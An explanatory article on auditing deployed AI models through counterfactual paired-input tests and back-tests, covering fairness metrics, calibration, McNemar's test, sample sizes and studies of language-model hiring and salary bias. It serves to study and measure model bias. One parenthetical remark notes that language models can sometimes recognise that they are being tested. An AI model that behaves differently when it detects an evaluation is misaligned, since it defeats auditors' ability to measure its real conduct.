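# Counterfactual testing and back-testing of deployed AI models

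## What the two kinds of test ask of a model in use

Counterfactual testing and back-testing are two methods of auditing a deployed AI model, meaning one whose outputs already reach users or help decide things about people. Examples include credit-scoring models, tools that rank job applicants, clinical risk scores and chatbots. In a counterfactual test, an auditor checks whether the model's output would change if a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic were different. In a back-test, the auditor compares the model's predictions for a past period with what happened. The auditor may work for the company that deployed the model, a firm it hires, or an outsider such as a regulator or a newspaper.

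Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish retrospective audits, which evaluate a system's past behaviour, from prospective ones, which take place before release or examine use cases that have not yet arisen. A back-test is retrospective. A counterfactual test is something of a hybrid, because the auditor often takes a real past application and alters it to describe someone who never applied.

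### One loan application

Lenders have scored credit applicants with statistical models since the late 1950s. Suppose a woman applies for a $15,000 car loan. The facts that go into the lender's model are called inputs. Her income and the size of the loan come from the application form, while her late payments, her debts and the age of her accounts come from a credit-reporting agency. A typical model uses eight to fifteen inputs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

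The model computes a score from the inputs. Here the score is a 12% probability that she will default. (With most commercial scores, a higher number means a safer borrower.) The lender approves everyone whose predicted risk is under 15%, so it approves her. The lender sets this threshold, which is not part of the model, and lenders differ in how much risk they will accept.

A year later, the borrower has either kept up her payments or not. The lender's database records this outcome as a label. A common rule labels an account "bad" once it is ninety days behind, and "good" otherwise. A borrower who is eighty days behind when the year ends is therefore labeled good, even if she never pays again. Credit scores usually look further ahead, over 18 to 24 months, but any fixed period can mislabel borrowers who fall behind near its end.

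The lender's software logs the inputs, score, threshold, decision, date and model version, and adds the label when it arrives. Both tests use this log.

A counterfactual test can check whether the lender would still have approved the applicant if she were a man. The auditor takes her stored inputs, changes her sex and runs the model again. Suppose the score rises from 12% to 14%. The decision stays the same because 14% is still under the lender's threshold. If the threshold were 13%, she would get the loan and her male counterpart would not. Two matched inputs that receive different decisions are called a discordant pair.

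A back-test checks whether predicted risks match what happened. One borrower's outcome cannot show this, because a 12% risk of default is compatible with her repaying and with her defaulting. The auditor has to gather everyone to whom the model gave a risk of about 12% and count the defaults. If the predictions are accurate, about 120 of every 1,000 such borrowers should have defaulted. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. A model can rank borrowers correctly without being well calibrated. In figures the Federal Reserve published in 2007, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people with FICO credit scores below 520, compared with less than 1% among those with scores of 760 or above. The score clearly ranked people by risk, but such a ranking does not establish that a stated 12% risk is accurate. Checking that requires many cases,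 whereas a counterfactual test can yield a finding about a single application.

### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law or the auditor forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. For American lenders, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act sets out these traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a federal rule, lists them as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law.

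The loan example was simplified, because an auditor often has no field for race or sex to change. American credit records contain neither, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars both from credit-scoring models. But other inputs, called proxies, can still carry information about a protected characteristic. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many settings an address predicts race with fairly high accuracy. Because of proxies, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) dismisses "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair as long as it never receives the characteristic itself.

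Auditors run counterfactual tests in two ways. In a paired-input test, they change only a characteristic such as sex, or a signal of it such as a first name, and rerun the model. In a causal counterfactual test, they also change anything they assume the characteristic affected. For example, if they assume a woman would have earned more as a man, they raise her income in the input. The criterion known as counterfactual fairness is based on the causal version. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that this version relies on assumptions that data alone cannot test.

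### Comparing groups

Much auditing simply compares rates between groups, without using pairs or causal models. The table below uses invented numbers for the same lender, with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. For simplicity, the model gives only two scores, 10% and 40%, and the threshold stays at 15%. The table also shows whether refused applicants would have repaid a loan, which a real lender never observes (the problem of selective labels).

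| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicted risk 10%, approved | 700 | 500 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 630 | 450 |
| Predicted risk 40%, refused | 300 | 500 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 180 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 50% |
| Approval rate among good borrowers | 78% | 60% |
| Default rate among the approved | 10% | 10% |
| Default rate among the refused | 40% | 40% |

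Demographic parity requires equal approval rates regardless of outcomes. This lender fails it because it approves 70% of one group and 50% of group B. The impact ratio measures the same gap by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For group B, it is 50/70, or 0.71. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

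Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. The lender fails this test too, because it approves 630 of the 810 people who would repay in group A (78%) and 450 of the 750 in group B (60%). Equalised odds is stricter and also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Those rates are 37% in group A and 20% in group B.

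The lender's scores are perfectly calibrated. In both groups, 10% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default, as do 40% of those with a predicted risk of 40%. The scores therefore mean the same thing for everybody, but the lender still turns away far more of group B's good borrowers. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a score that American courts used to gauge whether prisoners would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalised odds, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was calibrated. They could both be right. Loftus and colleagues recount that two groups of researchers then proved that no score can satisfy both conditions, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups with identical rates of the outcome. The groups in the table have underlying default rates of 19% and 25%, a large enough difference to prevent the lender's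 scores from satisfying both.

Which measure should take priority is still disputed. One objection to demographic parity is that even a lender with perfect foresight would fail it by approving 810 people from group A and 750 from group B, which Hardt and colleagues think could hardly count as discriminatory. Another is that parity permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval percentages match. Equal opportunity avoids both problems but assumes the recorded outcomes are accurate. If the police are more inclined to find parole violations among minorities, a model can match those records, satisfy the criterion and pass the bias on. Auditors continue to use both measures. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), for example, uses demographic parity (which it calls statistical parity) and equal opportunity as its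 two criteria. Parity and the impact ratio need only decisions and group membership. Equal opportunity and calibration also need labels, so these two amount to back-tests broken down by group.

Improving a model on one of these measures can make it worse in other ways. To raise approval among group B's good borrowers to 78%, the lender would have to approve about 222 of the 500 group B applicants with a predicted risk of 40%, while still refusing every group A applicant with that score. This would close the gap in equal opportunity, but the lender would then be treating people with identical scores differently because of their group.

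Group rates also do not answer the counterfactual question. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 34.6% of the women and 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study, an impact ratio of 0.78. But individual departments made the decisions, and each admitted women and men at about the same rate. The overall rates differed because women more often applied to the most selective departments. Changing the sex on an application to one department might well have made no difference. Whether the overall result was fair depends on why women applied where they did, which cannot be determined from the admission rates. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that a test using only outcomes, predictions and group membership cannot distinguish between different causal structures that produce the same numbers.

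The legal standing of such ratios in the United States is unsettled. They have served as evidence of disparate impact, where a policy that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate reason. In April 2026 the CFPB removed that doctrine from Regulation B, and two organisations sued over the change in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a report for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. In employment law, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule rely on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to propose rescinding the guidelines, but the law firm Ogletree notes that this plan does not yet change the law.

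### Accurate models and even-handed ones

A model can pass either kind of test and fail the other. Suppose a lender's model uses sex as an input. Among applicants with one particular credit history, 18% of men and 12% of women default, and the model predicts exactly those rates, so it passes its back-test. But if the lender refuses applicants whose predicted default rate is above 15%, it approves every woman with that history and refuses every man. Every matched pair is then discordant, so the model fails the counterfactual test. More data would not fix this, because the predictions are already accurate and the objection to using the difference between men and women is legal or moral.

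Suppose a lender's model uses neither sex nor any proxy for it, and predicts a 5% risk of default for every borrower. When the auditor changes an applicant's sex, the prediction stays the same. If 15% of the borrowers then default, the model has understated the risk by a factor of three, and the counterfactual test did not detect the error.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Before release, developers commonly hold back part of their data and learn a good deal by checking the model's predictions against it. But the held-back cases usually come from the same period and similar applicants as the rest, and nobody can back-test the live predictions until their outcomes arrive, which takes a year in the loan example. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which American bank regulators issued jointly in April, therefore pairs validation, generally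 before first use, with monitoring throughout the model's use. It lists back-testing among the ways to compare outputs with real outcomes, and it tells banks to watch for changes in products, clients, data and markets. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI.

A change in the population can make an old test result outdated even if the model stays the same. Suppose that changing an applicant's sex from female to male always raises the predicted risk by two percentage points. The decision then flips only for women whose predicted risk is between 13% and 15%. If 3% of female applicants are in that range when the auditor runs the test, and 9% are after the lender starts advertising to people with shorter credit histories, the share of discordant pairs triples.

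Products and users change too. A lender may start using its car-loan model for home-repair loans, or its loan officers may stop overruling scores they used to question. Predictions can also alter outcomes, an effect called performativity. For example, a high predicted risk can lead to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers also replace models. The Federal Reserve reported in 2007 that they typically re-estimated credit-history models every couple of years, and more often in turbulent times. A test result applies to the version that produced it, which is one reason to record the version in the log.

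Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect these problems. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how to audit clinical risk models, warns that shifts after deployment can degrade fairness while aggregate performance looks stable. In the table, the lender approved 700 people from group A and 500 from group B, and 10% of each group defaulted, 120 people in all. Suppose that a year later it approves the same numbers at the same scores, but defaults fall to 8% in group A and rise to 12.8% in group B. There are now 56 defaults in group A and 64 in group B, which still total 120. The overall back-test result is unchanged, but the model now overstates the risk of group A and understates that of group B.

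Some rules already require repeated checks. According to Cen and Alur, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit before first use and another every year. The standard tools have been slower to include repeated checks. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two open-source fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at a single point in time. It also notes that a 2017 checklist of 28 tests for production systems includes a check for inclusion before release, but that none of its seven monitoring tests covers fairness.

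## Changing one characteristic and rerunning the model

Auditors took the paired-input test from economists who sent fictitious job applications to employers. Researchers could not tell from ordinary employment records whether employers preferred White applicants to equally qualified Black ones, because employers see details in an application that are missing from researchers' data. With fictitious applicants, researchers control everything the employer sees and can randomly assign names that suggest the applicant's race.

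### The field experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements got two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a distinctively Black name on one of each pair. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but did not suggest a Black person to many of the people asked. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name raised the chance of a callback by about as much as eight more years of experience.

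When the results were counted by advertisement, about 88% of the employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody. Of the others, 111 favoured the White names and 46 the Black names.

Kline, Rose and Walters later ran a much larger experiment, published in 2022 as *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, the companies had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

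Neither experiment could send an employer the same application twice, since the employer might notice. The résumés in a pair therefore differed in schools and past jobs, and the random assignment of names made those differences cancel out over many applications. A model can judge the identical application under two names, so the auditor sees both decisions. It is also far cheaper to question. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, point out that a comparable test of human recruiters would mean gathering everyone involved in hiring and handing them a stack of applications, and that people can behave differently when they know about the audit. (Language models can sometimes recognise a test too.)

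### Setting up the test

The auditor starts by choosing a decision and the population it applies to. The decision is usually better to measure than the score, because many changes in score don't affect the applicant's outcome. The population matters because, as in the loan example, changing the characteristic can change the decision only in cases near the threshold. If an auditor tests a lender's model on applicants with spotless credit records, the model will approve both members of every pair, and the test will look reassuring however the model handles harder cases. Drawing the base cases at random from the log of real applications avoids this problem.

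When real applications are unavailable or too private to use, the auditor has to write some. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write résumés in two steps. The first step produces résumés with no sign of who the candidate is. The second adds one signal, such as age or a disability, and leaves the qualifications unchanged, because a model that wrote both versions from scratch might accidentally make one candidate slightly better. They also include unqualified candidates, because a signal can wrongly help a candidate as well as hurt one.

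The signal can be an explicit field, a name or a pronoun. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two by adding one line to the top of real CVs, either a statement such as "Gender: Female" or a candidate's name. An explicit field is unambiguous, but a name is often the only signal in a real application. What else a name conveys, such as social class, is disputed. Using several names per group at least prevents the peculiarities of one name from being mistaken for an effect of race. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked language models to treat fictitious patients, using two names per group in one set of cases and ten in another. Where a case referred to the patient as "he" or "she", they changed the pronouns to match.

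Mistakes in generating the pairs can make a model look biased when it isn't. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five language models on job, credit and medical cases. In a side experiment on the wording of instructions, they found Black applicants rated 0.42 points lower than White ones on a five-point scale. This happened because their schedule for matching names to applications had given the Black names weaker applications. When they compared the two groups on the same applications, the gap almost disappeared. The safest design puts every name on every base case. If that is too expensive, each group should at least appear equally often with each case.

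The auditor then queries the system as its users do, with the same model version, instructions, settings and threshold. These details can affect the decision more than the patient does. In Young and Matthews's test, the reference patient, a White man, received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its configuration. The auditor should also submit some inputs more than once without changing them, to see how often the decision changes anyway, and count any answers the software could not parse. If these failures are more common for one group, dropping them will distort the comparison.

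### Fourteen language models as hiring managers

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to fourteen language models in June. They took 6,006 real American job postings, chosen to resemble those in Kline and colleagues' experiment, and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one.

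Each model received one candidate at a time, along with the firm, job title, location and date of the posting. The researchers instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

The table gives the results, with the flip rates worked out from the published counts. A positive net gap favours White names.

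| Model | Callback rate | Only White name called back | Only Black name called back | Flip rate | Net gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | 3.7% | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) |
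| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | 6.9% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | 4.1% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) |
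| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | 5.6% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin and four showed no clear gap. A second test used thirteen of the models and 48,048 pairs of men and women. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

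Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused it. That may be right, but the earlier generation consists of a single, unusually lenient model that approved 91% of candidates. They also say this model's racial gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap they give for human employers. The headline figure in Kline and colleagues' paper is 2.1 points, which is practically the same as the model's gap. The two gaps still differ in proportion, because when a model approves nearly everybody, a two-point gap makes little difference to the callback rate but means rejecting Black names about a quarter more often than White ones.

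GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, a difference the paper does not explain. The paper tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own instructions. A company's hiring product might use the same model with a full job description and different instructions.

### McNemar's test

In most pairs, the model accepts both candidates or rejects both. The name made no difference to the decision, so these pairs carry no information about which group the model favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs. It compares b, the number in which only the White name succeeds, with c, the number in which only the Black name succeeds. If the model favours neither group, each discordant pair is like a toss of a fair coin, so b and c should be about equal.

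GPT-3.5-turbo produced 953 + 443 = 1,396 discordant pairs. A fair coin tossed 1,396 times gives about 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations too high. McNemar's statistic expresses the same comparison in one number:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. If the model favoured neither group, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so 186 leaves no real doubt that it favours one. The same formula applied to Bertrand and Mullainathan's 111 and 46 employers gives about 26. With only a few dozen discordant pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

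The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, and it grows with the number of pairs. The effect size is the net gap, (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of pairs. Here it is 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. This equals the difference between the two callback rates, because pairs with matching decisions contribute equally to both.

### Flip rate and net gap

Changing the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decision in 5.8% of pairs, but the net gap was only 2.1 points because most of the flips cancelled out. Of the 1,396 flips, 953 favoured the White name and 443 favoured the Black name. The net gap can never be larger than the flip rate, but it can be far smaller. If the flips had split evenly, the net gap would have been zero, even though the name would still have changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs.

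Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b had the same net gap, each favouring Black names by 39 pairs, but Llama-3.3-70B changed its decision in 895 pairs and GPT-oss-120b in 2,803. An auditor who reported only the net gap would miss this difference and treat the two models as equally sensitive to names.

Flips can cancel out when a model favours different groups in different jobs. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern among human employers. There was practically no average difference between men and women, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Clothing stores, for example, tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. An auditor can look for such patterns by calculating the net gap separately for each type of job, although each subgroup then has fewer pairs.

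Some flips are unrelated to the name, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times and compared each run's top-five shortlists with those based on the average scores. In a typical run, 29.6% of the shortlisted candidates dropped out with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. When the researchers added a name or a demographic line, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped between 3.7% and 14.8% of its original shortlist, fewer than in the plain reruns. Without the reruns, an auditor could easily have blamed those changes on bias.

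Random flips go both ways equally often, so they raise the flip rate and make the net gap harder to measure precisely, but they don't push the gap in either direction. Gao and colleagues assumed that a temperature of zero made every decision repeatable, and they reported no reruns. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that this assumption is unsafe, partly because some of the services that run the models add their own randomness. It is therefore unclear how many of GPT-oss-120b's 2,803 flips the names caused.

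### Related pairs and many tests

McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs. If something about a posting makes a model favour White names, it may do so in all four, and the test would then overstate the evidence. For groups of m pairs whose results have a correlation of r, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With four pairs per posting and a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 60% more pairs to get the same precision as with independent pairs.

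Gao and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the intervals in the table cover the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the correction made little difference, since a formula that ignores the grouping gives the same interval to two decimal places.

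The choice of unit of evidence matters a good deal when there are few base cases. Young and Matthews wrote six cases of acute pain and ran each one many times. If each case counts as one piece of evidence, the strongest possible result is for all six to show a difference in the same direction, which would happen by chance 2 times in 64, or about 3%. More reruns cannot lower that probability. Young and Matthews relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases, written by a clinician.

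Testing many models, groups or outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests fourteen unbiased models at the usual 5% level has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of the fourteen models is about 0.36%. At that level, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast no longer show a significant gap, which leaves seven models that favour Black names.

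Bonferroni becomes very strict with hundreds of tests, so auditors often use the Benjamini-Hochberg method instead, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they flag. The auditor sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest and compares the kth of m values with 0.05 × k/m. The auditor then flags the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with all the smaller ones. Kline and colleagues used a related method to identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and expected at most about one to be a mistake. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, enough to produce about 69 false alarms at the 5% level if no real differences existed. They found no significant differences after applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

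### How many pairs are enough

Young and Matthews give 2.80 × s/√n as the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level, where n is the number of independent pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For yes-or-no decisions, each difference is +1, 0 or −1, so s² is the flip rate minus the square of the net gap.

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a one-point gap in a model with a flip rate of 5.8%. Then s is about 0.24, and the formula gives about 4,500 pairs. At GPT-oss-120b's flip rate of 11.7%, the auditor would need about 9,100. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, so a half-point gap at the lower flip rate takes about 18,000. Since the flip rate is unknown at the start, a small pilot is useful for estimating it.

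These numbers would be much larger without pairing. If the auditor gave the White names to one set of applications and the Black names to another, and the model approved about half of them, detecting a one-percentage-point gap would take about 39,000 applications in each group. Pairing removes the variation between strong and weak candidates, which would otherwise hide the effect of the name.

### When the test finds no gap

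A small test will usually find nothing, even if the model is biased. In the first part of Young and Matthews's study, each comparison between patients used 30 or 60 pairs from the six cases. No difference in opioid recommendations remained significant after correction, but the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They correctly say that they detected no difference, not that they proved there was none.

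To show that any gap is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor decides how large a gap would matter, for example one percentage point in either direction, and checks whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap above the margin and one against a gap below it. For GPT-oss-120b, the 90% interval runs from about −0.53 to +0.20, so the model passes with a margin of one point and narrowly fails with half a point. Gemma-4-31B's gap of −0.67 is clearly different from zero but still small enough to pass with a margin of one point.

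The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they can choose one that the model will pass. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin at the size of disparities that an earlier study reported. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. For job applicants, they could also exclude a ranking penalty as large as the published one, but only after seeing the first results and collecting more data. For credit and medical cases, their rankings were too imprecise to exclude such a penalty.

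They also checked whether their test could find bias by planting disparities of known size in the rankings. The test estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero, so the test could have missed a real disparity of that size. Few audits include such a check, though it is easy to add.

### Why flipping a race field says little about proxies

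A paired-input test measures only the effect of the input that the auditor changes. If a lender's model has no race field, or has one but gives it no weight, changing the applicant's race will not change the model's output, and the flip rate will be zero. The model may still treat racial groups very differently through proxies for race.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A live in the north of a city and 200 in the south, while for group B the numbers are reversed. A model approves 90% of applicants from the north and 60% from the south, whatever their race. Flipping the race field produces no discordant pairs, yet the model approves 840 people from group A and 660 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.79. Deleting the field would not change any decisions. If the model had been using race, deleting the field and retraining could shift the weight to the postcode.

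Details other than addresses can cause the same problem. Yashwant and colleagues mention a report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". An auditor who changed the first name from Emily to Greg but left a women's sports team on the résumé would have missed this, because both versions would have received the same penalty. Ul Haq and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own test, which did not alter schools, affiliations or career gaps, although these can reveal a person's background in real CVs.

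Young and Matthews suggest that explicit labels may also make language models answer unusually carefully, because developers train many of these models to respond cautiously to race and sex. Ul Haq and colleagues tested JEV, a model that returns decisions without writing text. Stating that a candidate was Asian rather than White lowered the score by 0.02 points out of 100, while using Asian rather than White names lowered it by 0.11. Both effects are tiny, but only the second was statistically significant, so an auditor who tested only the explicit label would have found no significant effect.

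An auditor can also change the postcode and rerun the model, but this measures the effect of living somewhere else. To decide how much of that effect to count as an effect of race, the auditor needs a causal model of why people of different races live where they do.

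## Why paired tests of language models disagree

Careful paired tests of language models have produced opposite results about whom the models favour. When Gao, Jiang and Yan asked models whether to interview a candidate, ten of the twelve newer models favoured women. When Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a candidate's salary, all five gave men a higher average salary. Both teams used thousands of matched résumés, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But they changed different things on the résumé and asked the models different questions.

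### Twelve versions of each résumé

Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public dataset that covers 24 occupational categories. They turned each one into twelve applications, with a male and a female version for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. Work history, education and skills stayed word for word the same. The versions differed in the name and honorific, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive words that followed stereotypes. For example, a man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman "empathetic" and a "people manager".

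GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and one model each from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families were given every version in two roles. One prompt described a recruiter who often relies on intuition under time pressure, and the other described a senior human-resources expert with fairness training. In each role, the model answered five separate requests about each application. Three asked for a salary, one for ten suitable job titles and one for a short recommendation. The planned total was 1,490,400 requests.

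When the prompt told the models to consider the entire profile, every model gave men a higher average estimate than women in both roles. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, and it appeared within all six groups. The researchers recalculated it under 48 combinations of analytic choices, such as whether to trim extreme salaries, and its direction never changed.

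### The name and the words around it

This comparison cannot show whether the models responded to "Mr. Ryan Allen" or to "technical lead". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on 300 of the résumés, in Black and White versions only. They combined the male name line (name, honorific and pronouns) with the female wording, and the female name line with the male wording. Together with the two original versions, this gave four average salaries. If S(m,f) is the average for a male name line with female wording, the two effects are:

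name effect = ½ [S(m,m) − S(f,m) + S(m,f) − S(f,f)]

wording effect = ½ [S(m,m) − S(m,f) + S(f,m) − S(f,f)]

The two add up to the original gap between men and women, S(m,m) − S(f,f). The table gives them as percentages of the average for the original female versions. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it.

| Model | Role | Name effect | Wording effect | Total gap |
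|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19 (n.s.) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45 (n.s.) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47 (n.s.) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

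The wording raised men's salaries in all eight rows. The name line had a detectable effect in four, where it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Two auditors of GPT-4o-mini could therefore have reached different results without either making a mistake. One who changed only the name line would have found no significant difference, while one who changed everything at once would have reported that the model favours men.

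It is debatable whether the wording effect is a gender bias. A technical lead may well earn more than a people manager, and Keita and colleagues accept that some of their phrases could be relevant to the job. A language model wrote the phrases, and no human raters checked how masculine or feminine they sound. The experiment still shows that when two bundles of cues lead to different salaries, job-related language can account for most of the gap.

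### What else a name signals

A name can suggest a person's age, social class, region, income or nationality as well as race and sex, so changing only the name does not isolate race or sex. If an auditor's White names were popular in the 1950s and the Black names in the 1990s, a model that favors younger candidates will appear to favor Black ones. Ul Haq and colleagues guarded against this by requesting names that were common among people born between 1970 and 2000. Class is harder to control for, because names that differ clearly by race often differ by class too.

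Even an honorific can signal more than gender. "Mrs." also indicates that a woman is married, and using it instead of "Ms." changed GPT-3.5's salary gap by about $500.

A model may also fail to detect the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind 504 of their applications. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. In most of the misses, they answered that they could not tell. Those two groups also ranked lowest on salary, on average. The models may therefore have been responding to whether an application signalled a minority background at all, or to the affiliations in the added clause, some of which a recruiter could count as experience.

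Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to separate race from whatever else a cue conveys. They replaced names with membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Open-weight models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, which could reflect race or the colleges' reputations. The researchers then found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from White candidates in a separate dataset, and neutralised it. The preference for the Black colleges shrank, which suggests that the models had inferred race. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because if the pattern came partly from names, it may include whatever those names convey about class.

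### Interviews, salaries, rankings and summaries

In most of the evidence from interview decisions, the gaps favour Black candidates over White ones and women over men. This was true of every gap that Karvonen and Marks found, and of most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in newer models. The salary estimates do not follow this pattern.

One possible reason is that an estimated salary is partly a forecast of what employers pay, and women still earn less than comparable men. A model could reproduce that gap in its salary estimates but handle the choice of whom to interview as a decision in which it should not discriminate. Keita and colleagues point out that the two results need not conflict, but did not test why the results differ. The two kinds of test do not always disagree, as GPT-3.5 favoured men in both.

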